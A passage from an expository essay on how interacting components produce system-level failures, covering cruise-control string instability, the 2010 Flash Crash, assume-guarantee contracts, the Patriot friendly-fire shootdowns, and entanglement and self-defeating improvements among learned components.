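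Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most tests, one car followed a leader that changed speed according to a plan. The manufacturers' software was a black box to the researchers, so they fitted a mathematical model to each car's recorded behaviour. In the model, a car's acceleration is

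$$\dot v = k_1\,(s-\eta-t_h v)+k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, $\eta$ is the gap it would keep at a standstill, and $t_h$ is the time gap. The value $k_1$ determines how strongly the car corrects its gap, and $k_2$ how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. The full model also includes a delay of up to about a second in sensing the car ahead. All seven models turned out to be string unstable, at both the shortest and the longest gap settings.

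They were not close to stability. Without the delay, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give for string stability becomes, for this model,

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \geq 2$$

With the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted, the left side is only about 0.3 to 0.9 across the seven car models and two settings. At its shortest setting, one of the cars, a full-size sedan, kept a time gap of 0.8 seconds, but it would have needed about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition. Its longest setting gave a gap of about two seconds but also came with weaker responses to the car ahead, so the sedan still fell well short of the condition.

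The team then checked the result on the road with seven of these sedans, all identical, following a computer-controlled leader at 50 miles an hour with the shortest gap setting. When the leader slowed by 6 miles an hour, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last slowed by 25 miles an hour, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. On average, each car amplified the slowdown by a factor of about 1.23.

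The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to a little under 34 miles an hour, which would have left the cruise control on. Tests on pairs of cars had therefore correctly shown that the line would be unstable, but underestimated how badly. The experiment covered only one type of car in one line, and Gunter and colleagues warned that commercial cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do.

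In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) put ten cars of various makes in a line on a Hungarian test track. They ran the cars at 30 and 40 kilometres an hour behind a programmed leader and changed the order of the cars between runs. With short time gaps, the typical dip in speed more than doubled between the first follower and the last. With medium gaps it stayed about the same, and with long gaps it nearly halved. In a full line of ten followers, doubling means that each car's dip is on average about 1.08 times that of the car ahead, and halving means about 0.93 times.

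Gunter and colleagues found the cars unstable at the longest gap as well, but they used a stricter test. They asked whether their fitted models could amplify any disturbance at all, while Ciuffo and colleagues compared the sizes of particular dips at the two ends of the line. Some of the long gaps in Hungary also exceeded four seconds, compared with about two in the American tests.

On a second track, the Hungarian tests showed how the environment can trigger the instability. The leader held an almost constant speed, but the end of a downhill stretch and the start of a climb disturbed the cars behind it. In one run with short gaps, the first follower slowed to 26 kilometres an hour and the last to almost 10, although no car had braked to start the wave. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that regulators treat adaptive cruise control as a comfort feature and set no requirements for its effect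 on traffic.

Human drivers do not always keep traffic flowing smoothly. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove round a circular track and a jam formed without any obstacle. But Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that 25 human drivers in a line on a straight road in China absorbed small disturbances, and no wave formed. They attribute this to the way drivers vary their gaps, especially the extra room that some leave at higher speeds. When they simulated a line of cars with cruise control, using values from Gunter and colleagues, six waves of slow traffic appeared.

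That comparison is between real people and simulated machines, and the simulation is probably exaggerated. Even in the calmest scenario, the simulated cars' typical acceleration or braking was about 6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. Zhou and colleagues warn against applying the results to all commercial systems.

Engineers can make a line of cars more stable by changing either the elements or the interactions. Electric motors respond faster than combustion engines, and Geffen, Shang and colleagues found in European test data that electric cars under cruise control drove more smoothly than cars with combustion engines (*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, 2026). Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 test of four cars that were string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control but stable with a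 version that also exchanged data by radio. According to *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022), stability is also possible without radio through multianticipation, which means responding to more than one car ahead.

Zhou and colleagues describe commercial cruise control as rule-based, although manufacturers keep the details secret. If that description is correct, these tests show that cars can form an unstable line without any learned components, and outsiders may lack a specification for hand-written software too. In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers in 100 cars on a motorway in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. Korbmacher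 and colleagues report that the controllers improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. Learned components can therefore improve an interaction when developers train them for that purpose.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets contain the same kinds of loop, but with far more participants. Traders and trading programs set prices through their orders, and the prices then influence their next orders, so each participant affects the rest through a shared environment. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then partly recovered. Kopetz and colleagues quote a newspaper report that shares in some prominent companies traded at as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. No economic news that day could explain the swings, and there is much less agreement about what happened in this case.

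In a joint report that autumn, the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to a large sale of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that an investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to protect an existing holding of shares. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to time or price".

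This rule creates a possible loop. High trading volume normally suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The regulators described fast automated traders doing just that. If the program sells $x$ contracts in one minute, and each changes hands $m$ times within that minute, counting the first sale, those trades alone will cause it to sell

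$$0.09\,m\,x$$

contracts in the next minute. The program's own sales would be enough to speed it up if $m$ were 12 or more. With a smaller $m$, its sales would still add to the volume from everyone else. The program had no price limit that would have stopped it.

According to the official account in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the seller sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Within four and a half minutes the E-mini fell 5%, and orders to buy it shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day. Some traders bought the cheap futures and simultaneously sold shares or share funds to profit from the price difference, which helped spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

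Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that the report "identifies what happened" (ThinkAdvisor, *Schapiro Kanjorski comment on flash crash report*, 2010). Kopetz and colleagues disagree. They argue that the crash can be explained in principle, but that nobody had done so even six years later. They say that there was no detailed record of the exact order of all the relevant events, and that analysts had no access to the specifications of the trading programs and could not replicate what the human traders did. They think precise timestamps and disclosure of the programs would have made an explanation possible.

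Others disputed the trigger. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes the data analyst Eric Hunsader, who blamed a separate sale of 3,000 contracts and the resulting flood of data, which overwhelmed the systems that process prices. Press reports had named the fund manager Waddell & Reed as the large seller. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the company called itself one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and said it had not intended to disrupt the market. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the crash.

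Later research by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues answers part of the complaint about missing records, because they obtained the record of every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits the idea that elements behaving as usual can produce a very unusual result. It appears to conflict with the popular account, repeated by Kopetz and colleagues, that the fall became so severe because high-frequency traders left, but both could be true because that account concerns the stock market and the study covers only futures.

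The two sides are partly using different standards of explanation. The regulators described a trigger and a mechanism, and the transaction data make it hard to argue that nobody knows what happened in the futures market. Kopetz and colleagues want the full sequence of events across all the markets, which would also show how much each participant contributed. Nobody has provided that, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the large sale to see whether prices would have crashed anyway. For some purposes the mechanism is enough, since an investor who knows about the loop can give a selling program a price limit, just as a programmer who knows about deadlock can make every process acquire locks in the same order.

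## Specifications, and what is lost when a component has none

A programmer can rule out deadlock without running any programs, by reading the order in which each one takes its locks. Premise 2 of the argument relies on this kind of reasoning from specifications. Premise 3 is that learned components weaken it. How much they weaken it depends on how much it could achieve without them.

### Reasoning from the parts to the whole

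An engineer can deduce how a whole system will behave from what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Together, a component's assumptions and guarantees form an assumption-guarantee contract. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens these contracts to component datasheets.

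Let $\mathbb{M}$ be the set of all conceivable behaviours, and let the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ each be a subset of it. A component whose possible behaviours form the set $B$ meets the contract $(A,G)$ if

$$B\cap A\subseteq G$$

Every behaviour of the component that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything.

Suppose a car has a distance sensor from one supplier and a brake controller from another, with these contracts:

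| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | There is no fog, and the obstacle is in view from at least 30 metres away. | Readings are within 1 metre of the true distance, and the latest is never more than 0.1 seconds old. |
| Brake controller | The road is dry and the car travels at no more than 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour). Readings are within 2 metres of the true distance, and the latest is never more than 0.2 seconds old. | The car stops at least 1 metre short of a stationary obstacle. |

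The controller's maker can show that it meets its contract. It brakes fully as soon as a reading drops to 20 metres, and on a dry road the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Just before that moment the latest reading was still above 20 metres, so the true distance was above 18 metres when the sensor measured it. In the 0.2 seconds since then, the car has covered at most 2.8 metres, which leaves at least 15.2. If the brakes act at once, the car needs

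$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{14^2}{2\times 7}=14\ \text{metres}$$

to stop, so it stops at least 1.2 metres short.

Whoever joins the two parts then only has to check that the sensor's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption about readings, and can do so without knowing how the sensor works. It does, because the controller allows an error of up to 2 metres and a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, and the sensor guarantees at most 1 metre and 0.1 seconds. The car will therefore stop in time whenever the remaining assumptions about fog, visibility, speed and the road hold.

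A new sensor can safely replace an old one if its contract refines the old one's, which means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the condition as $A_2\supseteq A_1$ and $G_2\subseteq G_1$, where each $G$ also includes every behaviour that breaks the assumption. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation that calculates the contract for a missing part from the contract for the whole and the contracts for the existing parts. A buyer who had the brake controller but no sensor could use this operation to find out what sensor to order.

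Now suppose the supplier offers a new sensor that has an average error of 0.2 metres but places one obstacle in a thousand 5 metres too far away. The average has improved, but the check fails because the car may have only 13.6 metres left when the controller starts to brake for that obstacle, and it needs 14.

Contracts cover only the interactions written into them. If hard braking drew so much current that the sensor restarted, the car could hit the obstacle even though the check had succeeded, because neither contract covers the power supply. The power supply would be a hidden channel between the brakes and the sensor. Loops also need extra care, since each component's guarantee may depend on the other's.

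### The tax calculator and the image captioner

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that engineers can't reason this way about learned components, because these have no specification in the usual sense. They compare two systems, each with three components.

The first system calculates taxes. One component works out how much of a person's income counts for tax, another works out the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. For any input, each output is either right or wrong, and getting 98% of returns right would not be acceptable. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income component is at fault. Fixing that component can never make the system less correct, although it may expose another bug that the first one had hidden.

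The second system writes captions for images. A detector looks for 1,000 kinds of object and gives each a confidence score. A language model, which never receives the image, writes 500 plausible sentences using the names of the detected objects. A ranker then compares the sentences with the image and picks one. The components have clear interfaces, and separate teams could build them, but no document defines a correct caption. Researchers built the system for a competition in which people judged the captions, and people can disagree. Developers use machine learning for this job because nobody has a full specification. When a caption is bad, the fault may not lie in any single component, and Kästner and colleagues cite an experiment in which correcting the detector's output made a caption worse.

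Even when a learned component's task has a clear right answer, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, developers do not expect the component to be right every time. Depending on the problem, they may find 99% accuracy merely acceptable or be pleased with 30%. They judge the component by its average accuracy, whereas the reasoning about the car's brakes depended on guarantees that hold for every permitted input.

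The argument applies to machine learning, not to all of artificial intelligence. Kästner and colleagues point out that many older planning programs work by logical deduction, and that engineers can often reason about them part by part.

### What follows from two accuracy scores

Suppose a system has two components, each 95% accurate, and succeeds only if both are right. On 10,000 inputs each makes 500 errors. The result depends on whether they make them on the same inputs:

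| Where the errors fall | Inputs on which both are right |
|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 9,000 (90%) |
| Independently of each other | 9,025 (90.25%) |
| Always on the same inputs | 9,500 (95%) |

In general, if the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, then

$$a+b-1\;\leq\;P(\text{both right})\;\leq\;\min(a,b)$$

The two scores alone can't narrow this range. The components' errors may well coincide in practice, because an image too dark for one is often too dark for another.

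The second component may also tolerate some of the first one's errors. A planner can brake correctly for a cyclist the detector has labelled as a pedestrian. If the two components' errors never coincide, and the second component still produces the right final output for 400 of the first one's 500 errors, the system succeeds on 9,400 inputs instead of 9,000.

The system could also succeed on fewer than 9,000 inputs. Developers may have tested the second component on perfect inputs prepared by hand. The first component's outputs may count as correct but differ slightly from those, for example because the boxes around pedestrians are a little off centre. The second component may then be less than 95% accurate on them.

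More components widen the range of possible success rates. Kästner and colleagues mention that Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, combined 18 learned models. If a system needed 18 components to be right at once, and each was 95% accurate, it could succeed anywhere from 10% to 95% of the time, depending on how the errors overlapped. If the errors were independent, it would succeed about 40% of the time.

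Kästner and colleagues write that accuracy "does not compose nicely". Engineers can infer something about a pair of components from their individual accuracies, but for a long chain the inference is too vague to be useful. To make it more precise, they have to run the components together, and the results apply only to that combination.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

An accuracy score is a weak contract. It guarantees only average performance, and only if future inputs resemble the test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed how much such a contract leaves open. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different components that score about equally well on the test set, in the same way that the equation $x+y=10$ is underspecified because many pairs of numbers solve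 it. Which component the developers get then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and other random steps in training.

In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the standard test set, the 50 versions averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The standard scores were of little use for predicting which versions would be most accurate on damaged images.

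The versions also differed on undamaged images. On average, two of them gave different answers for 16% of the standard test images and for 51% of a set that showed familiar objects in unusual settings. A team that retrains a classifier and gets the same score as before may see no reason to warn anyone, but about one in six of the outputs sent to the next component could have changed.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in software for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

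These models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones are much more accurate, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Even then, greater accuracy did not reliably remove the problem. A larger classifier scored better on damaged images, and its spread on pixelated ones was only 0.8 points. But its spread on images with altered contrast was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller classifier. The problem arises because a test constrains a model's behaviour only on inputs like those in the test, whatever the model's size. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each behaviour that a use requires. Developers first have to list those behaviours, which supplies part of the missing specification.

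### Telephone features and blog plugins

Kästner and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own argument, that most ordinary software lacks a specification as clear as the tax calculator's. Most specifications are informal text, many omit side effects or cover only part of the behaviour, and some exist only in developers' heads.

Telephone engineers dealt with the consequences long before learned components were common. Computer-controlled exchanges let engineers add optional features to the basic service. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a feature interaction as one feature modifying or influencing another in determining what the whole system does. *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) gives the classic example. A customer is on the phone when a second call arrives. Call forwarding would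 send the new call to another number, while call waiting would play a tone so the customer could answer it. Each feature works on its own, but they cannot both handle the same call.

Such conflicts were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features, which form 28 pairs. There were 37 documented interactions across 20 of those pairs.

In one of Zave's examples, Bob emails Alice under a false name through a service that forwards her replies to his real address. Bob then goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice next writes, the automatic reply comes from Bob's real address and reveals who he is, even though both features worked as their designers intended.

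More detailed specifications would not always help, because the right behaviour can depend on facts outside the system. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob's phone, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol's phone. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone. If Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary, the call should stop at Bob's phone, even though the features and settings are the same.

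Kästner and colleagues describe a similar problem with two WordPress plugins. One replaces the tag `[:weather:]` with a weather report, and the other replaces the characters `:]` with a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather tag into a face, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag. Anyone who looked at both plugins together could foresee this, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of plugins.

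Neither plugin's author can solve the problem by writing a better contract. Nobody could use two plugins together if each assumed it would receive the original blog post, and a plugin that allowed for any change another might have made could guarantee nothing useful about the post.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The worst outcome in the blog example is a garbled post, but hand-written rules have also contributed to deaths. Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at incoming threats. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years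 of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that these two shootdowns were 18% of all engagements by US Patriot units.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

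Friendly aircraft identify themselves by automatically answering a coded radio signal, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so. US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

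Two assumptions in this case were not guaranteed to hold. The battery relied on friendly aircraft to answer the signal, but the Tornado's equipment could fail and give no answer. The procedure for aircraft with failed IFF relied on the aircrew knowing about the failure.

The second shooting involved an interaction between a safeguard and the system's automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

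The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. The 60 or so Patriot units in the area could have had millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, two fatal mistakes would correspond to an accuracy of 99.9999%. A high average accuracy can therefore be just as misleading for hand-written software as for a learned component.

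Patriot's developers had some warning. Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed misclassifications. Software upgrades had not fully fixed them, and operators' training had not covered them.

### What the difference of degree consists of

Kästner and colleagues accept that ordinary software has weak specifications, and conclude that machine learning makes an old problem worse without creating a fundamentally new one. They do see a difference in what developers could do if someone asked. The developers of ordinary software can in principle write the missing specification, use it to settle which component is at fault, or renegotiate it with whoever uses the component. The examples differ on this and on two related points:

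| Component | Can anyone tell whether one output is right? | Is a single wrong output a defect? | Can its developers read the rule behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | Yes, from the tax rules | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone feature | Yes when it runs alone, but with others it may depend on what people want | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot's missile classification | Yes, at least afterwards | Yes, though some errors may be unavoidable | Yes |
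| Learned pedestrian detector | Usually | No, developers expect some | No |
| Learned image captioner | Often only by asking people, who may disagree | No, developers expect some | No |

Comparing the tax calculator with the captioner exaggerates the effect of machine learning, because the two systems differ in task as well as method. Tax rules are already written down, so there is little reason to train a network to apply them. A fairer comparison is between a learned pedestrian detector and Patriot's classification software. Both have to recognise real objects from imperfect signals, and nobody can fully specify what a missile looks like on radar or what a pedestrian looks like in the rain. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task and would remain if engineers wrote every rule by hand.

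The main remaining difference is that explicit criteria let engineers conclude more about inputs they have never tested. After the Tornado was lost, the British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. If the criteria are tightened, engineers can work out which flight paths still match, including ones that no aircraft has flown. With a learned classifier, they could add recordings of descending Tornados to the training data and retrain it. That might well fix the error, but it could also change how the classifier labels other aircraft, and an unchanged test score would not rule this out. Formal verification can prove some properties of learned components, but someone still has to specify those properties.

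Developers can also write partial specifications. Kästner and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring a captioner to always produce a short description, and recording the assumptions behind the choice of training data. Such statements help developers reason about combinations of components, though much less than a full contract does.

In a system of systems, only those who can read a component's rules have this advantage. A manufacturer can inspect its own hand-written cruise control, and so can an assessor to whom it gives access. The researchers who road-tested commercial cruise control had no such access, so they could find out how it behaved only by testing it, as they would with a learned controller.

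## Entanglement: when learned components depend on one another's errors

Engineers can use contracts to check whether a new component can safely replace an old one. Learned components make this check less reliable. A component trained on another's outputs also adapts to the errors in them, so replacing the upstream component with a more accurate one can make the whole system worse.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) named this problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper is about live products that use machine learning, and its basic case is one model with many inputs. If the typical values of one input change, the model may come to rely more or less on all the others. Adding or removing an input, or changing the training settings, can have the same effect. The idea extends to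 pipelines, where two learned components are entangled if changing one alters how well the other works, even though no interface has changed.

Ordinary coupling works through the interface, as in the mix-up between Fahrenheit and Celsius. An engineer can find such a problem by comparing the two interface descriptions. With entanglement, the descriptions still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. For example, a distance estimator may still send distances in metres, and they may even be more accurate than before.

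### A better distance estimator

Suppose a distance estimator always reads 10% too high, so it reports 55 metres for an obstacle 50 metres away. Developers train a brake controller on recorded readings, each paired with the braking a good driver would have chosen. The controller learns to brake at a reading of 55 metres as a good driver would at 50 metres, in effect multiplying every reading by 50/55. Nobody wrote that factor down, and it may be spread across thousands of parameters.

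The estimator's team then releases a version that reads 51 metres for the same obstacle:

| | Estimator reads | Controller acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimator, original controller | 55 m | 50 m |
| New estimator, original controller | 51 m | about 46 m |
| New estimator, retrained controller | 51 m | 50 m |

The estimator's error has fallen from 5 metres to 1, but the distance the controller acts on is now wrong by nearly 4 metres. The car brakes too early, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. If the old estimator had instead read 45 metres, the controller would have learned to scale readings up. It would then have turned a new reading of 49 into about 54, and the car would have braked too late, which is more dangerous.

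In general, if the old estimator reads $(1+b)$ times the true distance $D$ and the new one reads $(1+b')$ times $D$, the original controller acts on

$$D\,\frac{1+b'}{1+b}$$

which is correct only if the new estimator has the same bias as the old one.

A contract check could miss this. The old estimator guarantees readings within 10% of the true distance and the new one guarantees 2%, so the replacement passes. The check assumes that the controller works with any reading within 10%, which nobody established. The controller worked with readings that were 10% too high, and nobody documented that assumption.

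Hand-written software can have the same problem, since a programmer who noticed the bias might add a line dividing every reading by 1.1. But a colleague can find and delete that line more easily than a correction a model has learned. Sculley and colleagues describe almost the same case, in which a model is fitted to a badly calibrated signal and somebody later corrects the signal without telling anyone. One remedy they suggest is to keep a frozen copy of the old signal until the team has checked the new one, although the system runs on outdated information in the meantime.

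### Correction cascades and undeclared consumers

Entanglement can build up through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose a company has a pedestrian detector that works well by day and needs one that works at night. It trains a small model to correct the day detector's outputs, because that is quicker than starting again. Another team then needs a detector for rainy nights and trains a further correction on top of the night model. Sculley and colleagues call such a chain a correction cascade. If anyone improves the day detector, both corrections will adjust for errors that no longer occur. This can lead to what they call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate harms the whole system. They recommend either training the original model to distinguish the cases or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

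Retraining every affected component would help only if the developers knew which ones were affected. A component's outputs often end up in shared files or logs, where another team can feed them into its own system without telling anyone. That team's system is called an undeclared consumer, and the route between the two components is a hidden channel. According to Sculley and colleagues, engineers under deadline pressure naturally use the most convenient signal, so undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless the system restricts access from the start.

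The paper draws on experience and contains no measurements. It is good evidence that engineers at a large company encountered these problems, but it does not show how often improvements backfire or how much harm results.

### Harm that survives retraining

Retraining the brake controller solves the problem in the distance example. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that retraining does not always help. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one learned component better by its own measure and makes a component that uses its output worse, even after the second component has been retrained. If $v$ is the upstream component, $w$ the downstream one that uses its output, and $\ell$ the error of each on a fixed test, then

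$$\ell_v(v')\leq\ell_v(v)\quad\text{but}\quad \ell_w(w')>\ell_w(w)$$

where $v'$ is the improved version of $v$, and $w'$ is $w$ after retraining on the outputs of $v'$.

To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream component's error into three parts. Let $R$ be its actual average error and $R^*$ the lowest error that any method could achieve on the task. Between these are the lowest error that any component could achieve from the upstream outputs, $R_{\text{any}}$, and the lowest that a component of the type the developers chose could achieve, $R_{\text{type}}$. Then

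$$R-R^*=\underbrace{(R_{\text{any}}-R^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{type}}-R_{\text{any}})}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(R-R_{\text{type}})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

An improvement is self-defeating if at least one part grows by more than the others shrink. For example, if the three parts go from 2, 2 and 1 percentage points to 1, 4 and 1, the total rises from 5 to 6 even though the upstream error has halved.

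Upstream error comes from information that the upstream component loses or distorts. Suppose an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that identifies dog breeds from those representations can no longer tell the breeds apart, however long it trains.

Approximation error grows when the type of downstream model the developers chose is less suited to the improved upstream outputs than to the old ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the upstream model places each example at a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but the true boundary is curved, and the old, less accurate positions happened to be easier to separate with a straight line.

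Estimation error comes from limited training data. The downstream model might be able to represent the right boundary, but if that boundary has become more complicated, there may be too few examples to learn it from.

When a component uses two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well the models fit together. Wu and colleagues call this part compatibility error. Suppose two distance estimators have random errors of typically 4 metres, but whenever one reads too high, the other reads too low by the same amount, so their average is always right. Now replace one with an estimator whose errors are typically only 1 metre and unrelated to the other's. Even the best weighted average is now typically off by about 0.97 metres, and retraining the downstream component cannot recover the lost cancellation.

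Too much agreement between models can also cause harm. If an improved model makes exactly the same predictions as its neighbour, the downstream component gains no extra information from having both. Sculley and colleagues had already warned about this in ensembles, which combine the answers of several models and work well largely because the models make different mistakes.

### The KITTI experiment

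Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in the kind of system a self-driving car might use, which they tested on KITTI, a public collection of driving images. The system has two cameras side by side, so an object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. This shift, called disparity, is larger for nearby objects. A learned estimator predicts the disparity at every point, a fixed formula converts disparities into distances, and learned detectors use the resulting 3D points to find cars and pedestrians.

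The team trained the disparity estimator in two ways. The original version minimised errors in distance and the new version minimised errors in disparity. On the chosen test, which measured disparity, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The team then retrained the detectors on the new estimator's outputs. They used two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and scored them by average precision, a measure for object detectors (higher is better):

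| Detector | Score with original estimator | Score with improved estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby people | 44.10 | 46.14 |

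Car detection probably got worse because of upstream error. Distance $z$ and disparity $d$ are related by $z=C/d$, where $C$ depends on the cameras. A small disparity error $\Delta d$ therefore causes a distance error of about

$$\Delta z\approx\frac{z^2}{C}\,\Delta d$$

so the same disparity error matters 16 times as much at 40 metres as at 10. An estimator trained on distance has to be careful with faraway objects, while one trained on disparity can sacrifice them to do better nearby. Most cars in the images were fairly far away.

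The "improvement" therefore depended on the measure. If the team had scored the estimators on distance, the original might well have scored better. This makes the result less paradoxical, but it is still relevant because a team that supplies an estimator to several others has to choose a measure, and that measure may not suit all of them.

The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new estimator was more accurate. One detector still lost nearly 7 points. The other barely changed on this score but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on a second score, which measured positions as seen from above. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier data about distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with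 the new estimator than with the old one.

For Point-RCNN, however, the remedy only restored roughly the original performance, with a score of 34.20 compared with 34.42 for the old estimator and the full training data. Frustum PointNet improved from 43.02 to 46.14. The tables give one score for each combination, so chance differences between training runs might explain drops of about a point, as in car detection, but are less likely to explain the loss of 7 points.

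### Repairing an image captioner

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment on the image captioner that Kästner and colleagues contrasted with a tax calculator. The researchers wanted to know which of the captioner's three components was most worth improving. Building better components would have been expensive, so they paid people online to imitate them. For 1,000 images, these workers corrected the detector's list of words, removed the language model's implausible or clumsy sentences, or picked the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers then fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components unchanged, and asked people to judge the new captions.

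| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

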